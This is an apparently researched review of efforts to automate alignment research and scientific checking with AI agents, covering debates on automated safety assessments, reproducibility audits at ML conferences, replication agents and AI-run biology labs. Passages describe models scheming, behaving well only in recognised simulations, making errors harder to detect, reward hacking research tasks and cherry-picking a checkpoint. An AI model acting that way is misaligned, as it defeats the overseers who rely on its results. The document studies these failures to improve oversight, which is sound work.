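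All of this depends on faults showing up quickly. Chen and colleagues expect that some of the harder failures will appear only when a model works by itself for days. If five agents each test one method at a time and a fault takes five days to appear, testing 150 methods will take 150 days, compared with two days for such a search here. Capabilities research gets feedback more easily and would not slow down in the same way, so alignment research could fall behind even if the agents were equally good at both.

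### The case for starting with experiments

Both studies bear on a dispute about whether AI agents should do alignment research. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that much of it is suitable for them. He sorts research by how people can judge it. Sometimes they only need to see whether a number has gone up, as in the Anthropic studies. In fields such as biology and physics, they also have to interpret results, but further experiments expose many wrong interpretations. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people can do little except think and argue, and they often continue to disagree.

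A lot of alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith thinks people could judge it about as well as they judge biology. It has an advantage over biology because researchers can inspect and alter a model at will and don't have to wait for cells to grow. Some of the rest is conceptual, such as deciding whether all the available evidence shows that a model is safe to release. He proposes automating the experimental work first, then using the automated labour to find better ways of judging conceptual work.

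He suggests several ways to do this. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to rediscover them with the model's help. Because the answers are known, this would show whether a given way of working with AI leads non-experts to the truth. Researchers could also plant subtle flaws in philosophical arguments and see whether people who had missed them could find them with AI help. Or they could train a model on easy problems, test it on moderately hard ones, and use the results to predict how it will do on problems too hard for anyone to check.

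Carlsmith also points out that people rarely judge a piece of work on its content alone. A detailed, consistent alibi is good evidence if the suspect could not have invented it, but much weaker evidence if the suspect is a brilliant liar. Similarly, a reviewer can learn more from an agent's paper if they know how the agent tends to behave, which experiments can show.

His strongest argument is against waiting. AI will probably speed up capabilities research whatever alignment researchers decide. If alignment research moves only as fast as a small number of people can work, there may not be time for enough of it. On this view, agents whose work is partly unreliable could still be better than the realistic alternative, which is less research done in a hurry.

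### Errors that reviewers are least likely to see

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are less optimistic in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, published in May 2026, between the two Anthropic studies. They imagine a programme in which each generation of AI helps establish whether the next is safe. The programme ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming either. Carlsmith makes the same assumption for most of his argument, so the disagreement is about honest mistakes.

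Their main concern is that developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, which removes mainly the mistakes that people notice. In an invented example, an agent's work contains 100 errors. Reviewers catch 90% of the 80 visible errors and none of the other 20, so they find 72 and miss 28. Training then removes 90% of the visible errors and none of the others.

| | Before training | After training |
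|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | 80 | 8 |
| Invisible errors | 20 | 20 |
| Errors that reviewers find | 72 | about 7 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 28 | about 21 |

The work has improved, since it contains fewer errors, both detected and undetected. But reviewers now find a tenth as many errors as before and may wrongly conclude that the work is ten times as reliable, when the number they miss has fallen by only a quarter. Training could also increase the number of undetected errors if it rewards an agent for making its errors harder to detect. The example leaves this out, and nobody has measured how often it happens.

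Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no human researcher would make them. For example, an agent evaluating a model might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Agents also produce more work than people can read closely. Even a task with a clear score involves many small decisions, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a conversation, and an error in any of them can affect the conclusion.

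Physics and biology have similar problems but have still progressed because later experiments exposed earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't depend on this, because the decisive test of an assessment is to deploy the model where it could do serious harm. If the assessment was wrong, the test itself may be catastrophic. Waiting for the true outcome before acting, as one might with a drug or a new material, isn't possible here because the outcome is only known once the model is deployed.

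Chen and colleagues answer that their own kind of work is comparatively safe because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person, decides whether a fix works. This is a good answer for scoring a fix against the benchmark, but a person still has to judge whether the benchmark represents the fault well enough. The team that closed 70.9% of the gap on one test also had an objective score.

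Carlsmith could reply that his rehearsals avoid the danger. Researchers can test their checking methods on questions whose answers they know, using models too weak to do much harm, and make their mistakes there. Bowkis and colleagues also recommend such experiments, but they doubt that success will carry over to questions without known answers, because nobody can directly measure whether it does. Success on easy, moderate and hard questions is some evidence about still harder ones, but it can't reveal a failure that appears only on questions too hard for people to check.

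The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Carlsmith concedes that a safety assessment is partly conceptual work, and that an error in it may leave no second chance, whereas an error in ordinary AI development usually wastes a training run. Bowkis and colleagues don't oppose automation itself, but they want better methods before people rely on it for a safety assessment. The Anthropic studies support Carlsmith only on whether agents can do useful experimental work. The two sides differ most on whether people can combine many such results into a reliable verdict on a new model, which the studies don't test.

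### The "automation collapse" argument

*Automation collapse* (2024), an earlier essay from the same institute, describes a related problem. Suppose an agent invents a training method meant to produce safe models, and people judge it only by experiments on the resulting models. To trust the method, they need a reason to believe that the experiments would expose an unsafe model. That reason has to cover the agent, its working environment and the tests together. But anyone who has such a reason has in effect designed a safety method and left the agent to fill in the details, so their plan needs the same scrutiny as any other safety method that people design.

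To avoid the collapse, people need to judge the agent's method and reasoning as well as its results. This gives them evidence beyond the tests, but only if they can follow the reasoning, which Bowkis and colleagues doubt. The essay also advises asking whether a simpler arrangement would do, since an agent with fewer possible actions is easier to analyse. For example, if an agent's main contribution is to find prompts that make a model misbehave, people could train a model for that single purpose instead of using an agent that does open-ended research.

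Readers of the essay raised a good objection. If experiments count as evidence only with an argument for why they would reveal a problem, then human approval needs a similar argument for why people would notice a bad method. By that reasoning, the plan in which people read everything also fails. The objection shows that the argument applies beyond AI, because all evidence depends on assumptions about how it was obtained. A human-designed method that people judge only by its test results has the same weakness.

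Agents can take over the search for methods, but somebody still has to justify the test. In the April experiment, agents raised the PGR for $18,000, but this doesn't help show that a high PGR on two small models is evidence of how well people could supervise a system far more capable than themselves. Automation is still useful, and the essay doesn't claim otherwise. A search that takes days instead of months is worth having even if the justification takes as long as before.

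### Ten studies that share one proxy

Even if every study is sound, people can make mistakes when combining their results. Suppose each of ten studies produces a result that is three times as likely if a new model is safe as if it is unsafe. If the studies are independent, the ratios multiply to 3^10, or 59,049. Someone who initially thought safe and unsafe equally likely would then put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 1 in 59,000.

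Now suppose all ten studies rely on one proxy, such as how the model behaves in simulated situations. A safe model passes every study. If the model is unsafe, there is a 30% chance that the proxy is misleading, perhaps because the model recognises simulations and behaves well in them, and the model then passes every study too. Otherwise the proxy works, and the unsafe model has only a 4.8% chance of passing any one study.

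With these numbers, an unsafe model passes a single study with probability 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.048, or about a third, so one study still favours safety by 3 to 1. An unsafe model passes all ten with probability 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.048¹⁰, or almost exactly 0.30, so the ten studies together favour safety by 1 to 0.30, or 3.3 to 1. The last nine studies add almost nothing because they repeat the check for luck without reducing the doubt about the proxy.

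| How the ten studies are related (invented numbers) | Combined odds that the model is safe | Chance that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 59,049 to 1 | 0.002% |
| All on one doubtful proxy | 3.3 to 1 | 23% |
| Five on each of two proxies that fail independently | 11 to 1 | 8% |
| Probably independent, but with a 10% chance that all share the doubtful proxy | 33 to 1 | 3% |

A second proxy is therefore worth more than any number of further studies on the first. The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a large body of research, because a 10% suspicion that the studies share a flaw lowers the odds from 59,049 to 33. People who want odds of thousands to one have to be almost certain that there is no such flaw. Reviewers with the same blind spots cause the same problem in the comparison of peer review and replication.

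Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example in which ten papers all assume the same theory of how AI models behave. They expect automated research to be more correlated than human research, because copies of one model share their training and its biases. The Anthropic agents' work shows some of this correlation. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods in the August study used the same basic technique. When Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas to start from, the agents' methods were more varied at first, but the extra variety had disappeared after about 20 methods. Agreement among such agents is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of laboratories.

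The tests in the August study are partly independent, because the benchmarks came from different research groups and the failure of training on a single benchmark shows that they don't all measure the same thing. Passing several of them is therefore stronger evidence than passing one several times. But all of them test models in artificial situations, and Claude models did the auditing and much of the monitoring. Using another company's model as the auditor, or having people read a random sample of the conversations, would remove one shared source of error with little extra effort. Removing the dependence on artificial situations is harder, because it requires evidence from real use.

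Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways to make it easier to check how evidence is added up. Safety engineers already draw networks that show which pieces of evidence depend on each other, and alignment researchers could do the same. Agents could also condense a large collection of papers into a few new experiments that people have time to examine. This would reduce the number of dependencies, but people would have to trust that the agents left out nothing important.

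Another of their proposals would measure the problem directly. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with the help of other agents. Because the first team knows how many errors were planted, the exercise would show how many the second team missed and of what kind, much as the planted-error studies did for medical reviewers. Like those studies, it would not cover kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

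## AI agents that rerun published research

Replicating a laboratory experiment can take years and tens of thousands of dollars, as it did in the cancer project. An experiment that consists only of code and data is much cheaper to repeat, and an AI agent can often do it in under an hour. In 2026 people used agents to check papers from the machine-learning conferences STAI-X, MLSys and ICML.

### The audit at STAI-X

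Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, describe how STAI-X audited 36 accepted papers before publication. A paper with unresolved problems could not appear in the proceedings. The procedure had five steps:

1. The authors submit their code and data with a checklist that has a row for each figure or table of results. They name the command to run, the output to expect, the running time and how closely the numbers should match. They also state whether their materials can reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all, and why.
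2. A main agent gives each figure or table to a separate checker agent, which compares the code with the paper and has 30 minutes to run what it can.
3. A verifier agent reviews the checker's evidence and decides whether the authors need to explain or repair anything. If they have already declared a limitation, for instance that some data are private, it usually makes no request.
4. A person approves or rejects each proposed request. Approved requests go to the authors on GitHub, a website for sharing code, together with the evidence.
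5. The authors reply or revise their materials, agents check the response, and a person decides whether to close the request.

Dong and colleagues illustrate this with an invented paper that reports errors of 0.80 and 0.60 for two models, while the code returns 0.64 and 0.36. The invented paper's authors explain that their script printed the mean squared error but labeled it as the root mean squared error. They fix the code by adding the square root, and when the agent reruns the script, the results match the paper's figures, which were correct.

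In the real audit, agents checked 133 results. They got new output for 48, sometimes only from a reduced version of the experiment. For three of the 48, the output was incomplete or did not match the paper. Limits on time or computing power prevented a full check of about half of the 133 results.

After human review, the conference sent 20 requests to ten research teams about their papers. Fourteen concerned missing code, nine of them in a single paper. The others concerned missing data, programs that crashed, and code that differed from the paper. All ten teams updated their code, and two also revised their papers. Reviewers closed all 20 requests, but in six cases the agent had only confirmed that the missing code had been added and had not reproduced the result. The audit therefore did more to complete the papers' materials than to establish whether their results were right. Nobody had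 planted errors in the papers, so the audit can't show how many problems the agents missed.

The agents also made mistakes that people had to correct. In one case, an agent reported that a calculation was missing, but a reviewer found it elsewhere in the submitted code. In another, the agent would have kept a request open because it had not remeasured some running times, but a reviewer redrew the graph from the authors' measurements and accepted that as enough.

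All the commands in the first round ran for a total of only 6.3 hours, and when Dong and colleagues later repeated the audit on ten papers, each paper took about 40 minutes. Authors also had to fill in the checklists, and reviewers had to read every proposed request and compare every regenerated graph with the published one. Dong and colleagues suggest that future audits record the time people spend on this work, which will determine whether the procedure can work at a conference with thousands of papers.

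### How the authors' answers changed the audit

To test how much the checklist mattered, Dong and colleagues repeated the audit on the ten papers that had received requests, three times with completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The agents concluded that the authors needed to act in 68 of 117 assessments (58%) with completed checklists and in 84 (72%) with blank ones. Results varied somewhat between identical repeats, but every audit with blank checklists produced more requests than any audit with completed ones.

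Fewer requests could mean fewer false alarms or more missed problems. In some cases the authors' answers clearly helped. One team estimated that the first stage of its experiment would take six to ten hours and named a shorter analysis that an agent could run separately. The agents skipped the long stage, tried the short one, and found that its script was missing.

In another case, the checklist answers led agents to miss a problem. The authors had instructed checkers to assemble a table from saved results, and all three agents with the completed checklist did only that. One agent with a blank checklist traced the numbers back to the underlying data. Its recalculated table matched the published one, but the code that had generated the data used a different threshold from the one described in the paper.

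This would matter even more if an AI agent had produced the research, because the agent would be writing the instructions for its own audit. Those instructions could also omit a mistake the agent made unintentionally. A laboratory could reduce this risk by having one agent follow the producer's instructions and another start from the published number and trace it back. A person would then need to check only where the two agents' findings differ. The extra run would take only 40 minutes per paper.

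### Thousands of papers in 19 days

Dong and colleagues report that MLSys 2026 also asked authors to respond to an agent's findings and had the agent check their fixes. For some papers, the agent read training logs that the authors supplied instead of repeating the training. That part was a process audit and depended on the logs being accurate.

The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions initiative was much larger and more loosely organised. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and alphaXiv invited volunteers to point their own coding agents at the conference's papers. According to Hugging Face's guide for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, each agent received a paper and any code its authors had released. If there was no code, the agent had to write its own, so the initiative included replications as well as reproductions. The agent had to run a substantial experiment for each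 claim where feasible, label anything smaller as a toy, and publish a logbook with its commands, scripts and output.

An automated judge then gave a verdict on each claim. The rules published by Hugging Face (2026) gave a volunteer two points for fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim, one point for a toy version and nothing otherwise. Scoring positive and negative results equally removed ordinary publishing's bias towards positive ones. The organisers verified the prize winners' results themselves.

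Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) were reproduced in full. It found at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%, or about 510 papers. But different teams had reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and many other cases were inconclusive because materials were missing or the test was too small. These percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how many ICML papers are wrong.

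Some of the accusations were correct. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness and a paper whose code optimised a different quantity from the one in its equations. Authors confirmed several findings and began making corrections. Other accusations were false. Dong and colleagues describe one that the organisers withdrew after finding that the volunteer's agent had compared running times in different units.

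A commenter who replied to ProCreations, the participant in second place, counted the published verdicts again and found 405 claims in 240 papers that the judge had marked as both verified and falsified. This is one person's count, but the number of papers is close to Abid's 242. One of the disputed claims was a mathematical statement about a range of values that included the endpoint, 2/3. ProCreations tested the endpoint and found that the statement failed there. Another participant tested values between 0.1 and 0.5, found that it held, and dismissed a miss near the endpoint as slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each contained evidence for its own conclusion. A person who compared them would have seen that only ProCreations had tested the endpoint.

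Other logbooks record tests of the wrong thing. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, a participant measured whether a language model solves more problems when it gets several attempts. The participant justified this by saying that most of the conference's papers on language models claim better accuracy, reasoning or efficiency, but that doesn't show that the measure tests any particular paper's claims.

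There is better evidence on how often agents report discrepancies that aren't real. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had agents compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. Code was available for 87 of the papers, in which the agents reported 609 discrepancies. Eleven researchers examined 120 of the findings and judged two incorrect and another ten trivial. If those 120 are typical, about ten of the 609 are incorrect and 50 are trivial. People could sort these out fairly quickly because each finding cites a specific place in the code and the paper.

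That error rate covers only the problems the agents reported, so it is little help in estimating how many they missed. In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) propose comparing agents' audits of 1,149 papers with problems that people had already reported on GitHub. This would measure some of the misses, but not problems that nobody had noticed.

### Replication from the paper alone

An agent that writes its own code from the paper can't inherit a bug in the authors' code. It also avoids the difficulty of getting old code to work. Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tried to reuse 97 packages of code and data from two conferences that had already evaluated them, and succeeded with only 43 (*Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results Reproduced Badges*).

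Reproducing a paper by writing new code takes a person a long time. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* describes one researcher's attempts to do this for 255 papers, of which 162 (64%) succeeded. In CORE-Bench, an early test for AI agents, the agent had to run the authors' code and answer questions about the paper. In PaperBench, another early test, it had to replicate 20 papers from scratch.

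Replicating a paper from scratch is difficult mainly because the paper leaves out much of what the researchers did. They may have tried several training speeds, discarded some damaged files and restarted a failed run, then described only the final method in two paragraphs. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) compares writing a paper to file compression that loses information. A replicator has to guess the missing choices and test them, and a wrong guess can make a true claim look false.

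In August 2026 Falck and colleagues presented Faraday, an agent trained to rerun published research. A fairly small model, with 27 billion weights, plans the work and directs a much larger coding agent, GPT-5.5. The researchers built 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. For each task they removed one graph of results from a paper and gave the agent the rest of the paper, a one-hour limit and a seventh of a graphics processor. The original experiment often needed far more computing than that, so the agent had to design a smaller one that tested the same claim.

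An AI judge, also running on GPT-5.5, scored each attempt. It could see the missing graph, read the agent's full record and rerun its code. It gave a mark between 0 and 1 for each of five things, and the average was the score:

- how closely the new graph resembles the original
- how well the result supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment really tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing time
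- whether the agent followed its instructions and did not cheat

Faraday beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of 68 tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences, a subject it had not trained on. Its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Some of the largest differences were in method. One task was to train a network to produce a regular rhythm, and training failed at first. GPT-5.5, working alone, pushed the network toward the expected rhythm and then picked a saved version that happened to show it. When Faraday's coding agent tried to set the network's weights by hand, Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly.

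The reliability of these scores depends on the judge. When the judge and a human expert ranked two attempts at the same task, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But two experts agreed with each other only about 65% of the time, so much of the disagreement is about what makes a good replication. Falck and colleagues had also chosen tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed strongly, so agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks.

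A bigger problem with using such an agent as a checker is that it earns two of the five marks for agreeing with the paper. An agent that runs a careful experiment and finds no effect could lose up to two fifths of its score. The tasks measure whether an agent can replicate results that are assumed to be right, and training on them might make it more inclined to find what the paper reported. To train a checker, researchers would also need papers with claims known to be false, and a score that rewards the agent for failing to confirm them.

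Hans and Bilionis (2026) found in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* that prompting can get an agent to replicate a paper's claims from its text, but that prompting alone doesn't reliably make the agent check whether its evidence supports those claims.

### A false claim that reproduces perfectly

Suppose an agent reports a new program that finds tumours in images of tissue. The agent tested it on 1,000 images, 150 of which show a tumour, and the program labelled 91% correctly. Nobody knows that 400 of the test images, including 60 with tumours, are copies of training images. The program has memorised these and labels them all correctly. It labels the other 600 healthy, which is right for 510 of them, so it gets 910 of the 1,000 right.

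People or agents who repeat the reproduction will get 91% every time. A second agent that wrote its own program and trained it on the same images would probably also get close to 91%, because the copies help any program that can memorise.

On 1,000 new images with the same share of tumours, the program is right 85% of the time, slightly less often than in the original result. A program that always answers "healthy" would be right just as often, so the checker needs to measure how many of the tumours the program finds.

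| What the checker measures (invented numbers) | Original images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Images labelled correctly | 91% | 85% |
| Tumours found | 40% | 0% |

If the checker changes only the measure, the program still appears to find 40% of tumours, because it has memorised 60 of the 150. The checker has to change both the data and the measure to learn that the program is useless. An auditor who thought to compare the two sets of images could also discover the copies.

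In one of the ICML papers in which Abid reports errors, padding tokens had distorted the evaluation results. Programs often add these filler tokens to make texts equally long. Rerunning the evaluation unchanged would have reproduced the distortion.

### When an agent's check is independent

The value of a second agent's agreement depends on what the two agents share. New data can expose copied images, lucky samples and errors in the original data collection, but only if they come from a different source. If the same hospital supplied the new images and its scanner marks every picture of a tumour, a program that merely recognises the mark will pass again.

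A separate implementation can expose bugs and differences between the code and the paper. It loses much of its value if the second agent copies the original code or adjusts its work until the numbers match the published answer. Falck and colleagues hid the original graph to guard against such matching, but a model may have learned about a famous paper during training. All the agents they tested did worse on more recent papers, and the researchers suspect this is partly because the training data contain less about those papers.

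Using a different model reduces the chance that both agents overlook the same error. The 2026 projects often relied on a single model. According to the commenter's recount, GLM-5.2 judged every logbook in the ICML initiative. In the Faraday study, GPT-5.5 wrote Faraday's code, competed against Faraday and judged the results of both. A model from another company would be better, though it may have learned from much of the same text.

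The first agent should also have no control over the measure of success. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that agents gamed 30.5% of open-ended research tasks without being prompted to, compared with 2.9% of narrow ones. They recommend testing an agent's work on evidence it did not control. In the tumour example, the laboratory could keep some images where the agent can't reach them, choose the measure itself, and calculate the result by running the finished program on those images.

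A plain rerun meets none of these conditions but is usually worth doing first because it costs little. If the original code doesn't produce the number in the paper, nobody needs to pay for new data until someone has explained why. If the rerun succeeds, the money is better spent on changing the data or the measure than on a second rerun.

### Experiments that agents can't rerun

An agent working at a computer can repeat an experiment only if everything it needs can be sent as files. USENIX, an association that runs conferences on computer systems, asks authors to submit their research materials for evaluation but can't accept physical objects such as computer hardware, because getting them to the evaluators would be too difficult. For A-Lab, an agent could reanalyse the stored X-ray patterns, but it couldn't remake a powder or examine it under an electron microscope.

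Even some purely computational experiments can't be checked quickly. Short experiments failed to refute some of the false claims that Abid reports, because the counterexamples appeared only in longer runs. If a training method becomes unstable in its third week, a 30-minute test will miss the problem, even if it is run a thousand times in parallel.

Both limits usually apply in biology and medicine. An agent can rerun the statistics of a cell experiment in seconds and find a mistake in the analysis, but it can't find out whether new cells would behave the same way.

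## Biology laboratories run by AI agents and robots

When an AI agent designs a biology experiment and robots carry it out, people can check the work by reading the instructions before the run and watching the instruments and early measurements during it. Afterwards, they can test the product, audit the records or repeat the experiment. An error usually does more damage the later they find it. Correcting a wrong volume in a written plan takes a minute, but a week later the error may have used up the reagents, the machine time and an irreplaceable sample.

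### How AutoDNA plans and runs an experiment

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, runs experiments on DNA and RNA. A user types a request in ordinary language, and six agents based on large language models plan and run the experiment. The preprint *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first described the system, and *Nature* published the final version on 4 November 2026.

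One agent plans the procedure, and a second searches the literature for it. A third manages the stock of reagents, so the planner can drop any procedure the laboratory lacks the reagents for. A fourth writes the code that controls the machines. A fifth schedules the code, runs it, checks the results and reports back to the planner. If the results are poor, a sixth agent suggests reasons and the planner tries again.

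The code-writing agent works from short descriptions of what each machine can do, which it extracts from the technical documentation. For example, a thermal cycler, which heats and cools tubes, can set a temperature and start a reaction. Without these descriptions, the agent wrote only an outline that no machine could run.

In one test, the agents looked for better conditions for building DNA strands one letter at a time with an enzyme. They compared two washing solutions, kept the better one, added a detergent and raised the concentrations of the enzyme and other ingredients. This brought the yield above 98%. They then tried to shorten the reaction, but the yield fell and they stopped. AutoDNA ran similar procedures side by side, which cut the search from almost 24 hours to under seven.

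The longest run stored digital data in DNA and read it back. In the preprint, this took 162.9 hours and 9,365 steps on 25 instruments. The *Nature* version took 11,382 operations, according to *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026). At the preprint's pace, that would take about 198 hours.

During the run described in the AutoDNA preprint, people only refilled reagents. Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) adds servicing the hardware to their duties in the final version. Refilling can introduce errors that go unnoticed. If somebody loads the wrong bottle, the agents may carry out a correct plan with the wrong liquid.

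### Checking the plan before the robot moves

AutoDNA's agents caught at least one serious mistake before a run, while preparing a test that detects a particular genetic sequence by making it glow. The code-writing agent compared its program with the instrument descriptions and found that the program left out a transfer of reagents. Without the correction, the machines would have heated and measured empty wells. The agent also added an unrequested command to close the tubes to prevent evaporation. These two examples don't show how often such checks succeed.

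AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, turns a chemist's request into instructions for a liquid-handling robot called Big Kahuna. PNNL (2026) says that this kind of automation lets researchers run five to ten times as many experiments as they could by hand. The test experiments were in chemistry, but biology robots also spend much of their time measuring and moving liquids.

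In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) compared 20 designs for the system. The designs differed in whether they used one agent or several, whether they used a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem in steps), whether they had calculation tools, and whether they checked their own work. Each design planned five experiments ten times, for a total of 1,000 plans. The team compared these plans with correct procedures written by experts, which had between six and 21 steps. During the test, a script, rather than a person, responded to the agents' questions by telling them to use their best judgement.

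The team scored the steps and the amounts separately. The score for steps, called F1, combines the share of the agent's steps that belonged in the procedure with the share of required steps that the agent included. A perfect plan scores 1, and the best design averaged about 0.87. For a 21-step experiment, that roughly equals writing 21 steps and getting 18 right. The best design for amounts had a typical error of about 3% of the range between the smallest and largest correct amounts.

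A plan can have all the right steps and still be badly wrong about amounts. One experiment called for vials of 500 microlitres, some containing 0.2% of an additive. That is one microlitre of additive, but the robot's stock solution was only 1% additive, so each of these vials needed 100 microlitres of stock. Agents without a reasoning model treated the stock as pure. With this mistake, an agent would add one microlitre of stock and get a hundredth of the intended concentration, and the robot would carry out the instruction with no sign of a problem.

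AutoLabs had two kinds of self-check. In a guided check, a model went one by one through a list of common mistakes, such as using the wrong set of vials. In an unguided check, it looked for any mistake in the whole plan and could revise the plan up to five times. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya et al., 2025, preprint) reports that guided checks mainly improved the steps and unguided checks mainly improved the amounts. Unguided checks reduced the error in amounts by 37% for the simplest design and by more than half for the others. Because unguided checks always used a reasoning model, part of the gain may come from the better model rather than the broader question.

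Four kinds of mistake kept recurring, and the checks did not fully eliminate them:

- adding solvent in more steps than necessary, which wastes time but does no harm
- miscalculating volumes when a stock solution was already diluted
- leaving out heating, stirring or opening and closing the vials
- using the wrong units

Some of the omissions seem to have occurred because the instructions given to every agent lacked details such as the suitable range of shaking speeds. A self-check that relies on the same instructions will probably miss the same settings. Giving the checker more information about the robot would help, as would asking someone who knows the machine.

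AutoLabs requires a person to verify the steps before the robot runs them. A rule-based program then translates the approved steps into the robot's file format, because the team found this more reliable than having a language model write the file. According to R&D World, the files loaded every time for the first four experiments and had occasional problems with the fifth, but the robot fully executed only two of the five. The 1,000 plans are therefore mainly evidence about planning. Also, a file that loads can still contain the wrong volumes.

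A person approving such a plan should recalculate the contents of at least one vial, since a hundredfold error is easy to miss in a list of plausible steps. The agents in this study used GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are far behind the models of late 2026, so current agents would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But an approver who sees mostly correct plans would also overlook the remaining mistakes more easily.

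### Watching a run that lasts a week

AutoDNA's 162.9-hour run averaged one step every 63 seconds, day and night, so nobody could sensibly approve each step. The run also had so many steps that, if any one failure would ruin it, even a 50% chance of success would require each step to fail no more than about once in 13,500 attempts.

Software can do part of the monitoring. AutoDNA checks its programs, tracks the state of its instruments, and can change the plan if a machine is busy. In a test with three users, one experiment needed a heater that another was already using, so the agents rewrote the code to use a thermal cycler. This and other scheduling changes saved 168.8 minutes compared with running the three requests one after another.

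The substitution was sensible, but if two batches later give different results, a scientist will want to know that they were heated in different machines. The log therefore has to record the original plan, what the agents changed, and why.

Instrument tracking can't reveal that somebody loaded the wrong bottle. To catch this mistake, a laboratory needs controls inside the experiment, such as one sample that should glow and another that should not. If the first stays dark, people can stop the run before the machines spend several more days on it, provided that a person or program checks the controls early enough.

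In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published in July by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) studied this problem in a computational biology laboratory. They followed scientists who were testing how well coding agents analysed videos of fruit flies. The agents controlled no robots, but the scientists had the same difficulty deciding what to watch.

One task was to work out when each of a fly's legs was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher, Ryo, first looked at a graph of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, something went wrong before the agent started to classify the steps. Ryo could check this at a glance, without reading the agent's code.

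But the graph can look right when the final labels are wrong. Some programming languages count the first video frame as zero and others count it as one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one frame. The code still runs, and the graph still shows the legs alternating. To catch the error, a laboratory could include, as a control, a short clip in which a person has already marked the exact frame when a foot lands, and check that the agent marks the same frame.

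### Reading the message back

The final result of a DNA storage experiment is unusually easy to check because people know what data should come back. AutoDNA translated data into the four letters of DNA, made the strands, stored them, read them with a sequencing machine and translated them back into data. In the preprint, it made 78 strands and recovered the data exactly.

In one demonstration, the researchers stored the sentence "Intelligence is the ability to adapt to change." This takes 376 bits in ordinary eight-bit characters, so random output would match it with a probability of one in 2³⁷⁶. If any stage had destroyed the message, the output would almost certainly not have matched, so a match is strong evidence that the whole chain worked.

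The comparison does not show that every step was right. In the earlier synthesis test, AutoDNA added each letter correctly about 97.7% of the time. At that rate, only about 83% of strands would be complete after eight letters. Most of the errors were missing letters, which were also the most common error in the storage run. The message can be recovered despite these errors because sequencing reads many copies of each strand, and the correct copies can outnumber the faulty ones. Checking only the recovered message would therefore not have revealed the problem. Wu and colleagues suspect that clumping magnetic beads caused many of the missing letters, but they have not yet solved this.

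The final check also depended partly on the system it was checking, because the planning agent handled both the encoding and the decoding. In principle, an agent that still had the original message could use it to fill gaps in the decoded one. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened, and somebody who had never seen the message could easily check by decoding the raw sequencing data with a separate program. Freedom Bunker reports that the team has put its code, sequencing data and agent outputs online, so outsiders could try this without a laboratory. Doing so would reproduce the decoding, but replicating the experiment would require another laboratory to write and read new DNA.

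AutoDNA's other tests also had known answers. For the genetic test, the team ran identical samples by hand, and the robot's measurements were statistically equivalent and led to the same diagnoses. In another test, AutoDNA found a cancer mutation called KRAS G13D, which clinical tests had already identified, according to Sözcü's *Yapay zekanın yönettiği laboratuvar ilk deneyinde kanser izini buldu*. These checks make it much more likely that AutoDNA can carry out established procedures correctly. But they come from the team that built it, and they provide little evidence about how far to trust it on questions with unknown answers.

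### Results that nobody knows in advance

*AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that adds language models and automated reasoning to Eve, an existing robot scientist. Researchers gave the system information about the genome and metabolism of brewer's yeast, along with earlier studies. It can pick out promising questions, recommend experiments, evaluate the results and revise its hypotheses. People still set the research priorities, judge the wider significance of the results and oversee the ethics.

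In the university's headline, "validates" means that the system tested its own hypotheses in the laboratory. This is much better than an untested hypothesis, but it isn't a replication. If the robot consistently dispensed too little of a nutrient, the same error could produce a false result and then confirm it in every later round.

Eve's predecessor, Adam, generated and tested hypotheses about yeast genes, and its results were published in 2009. According to *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a review of such systems, scientists later confirmed Adam's conclusions by hand. This was a better check than Eve's because working by hand removes errors that come from the robot, though not those that come from a shared batch of yeast.

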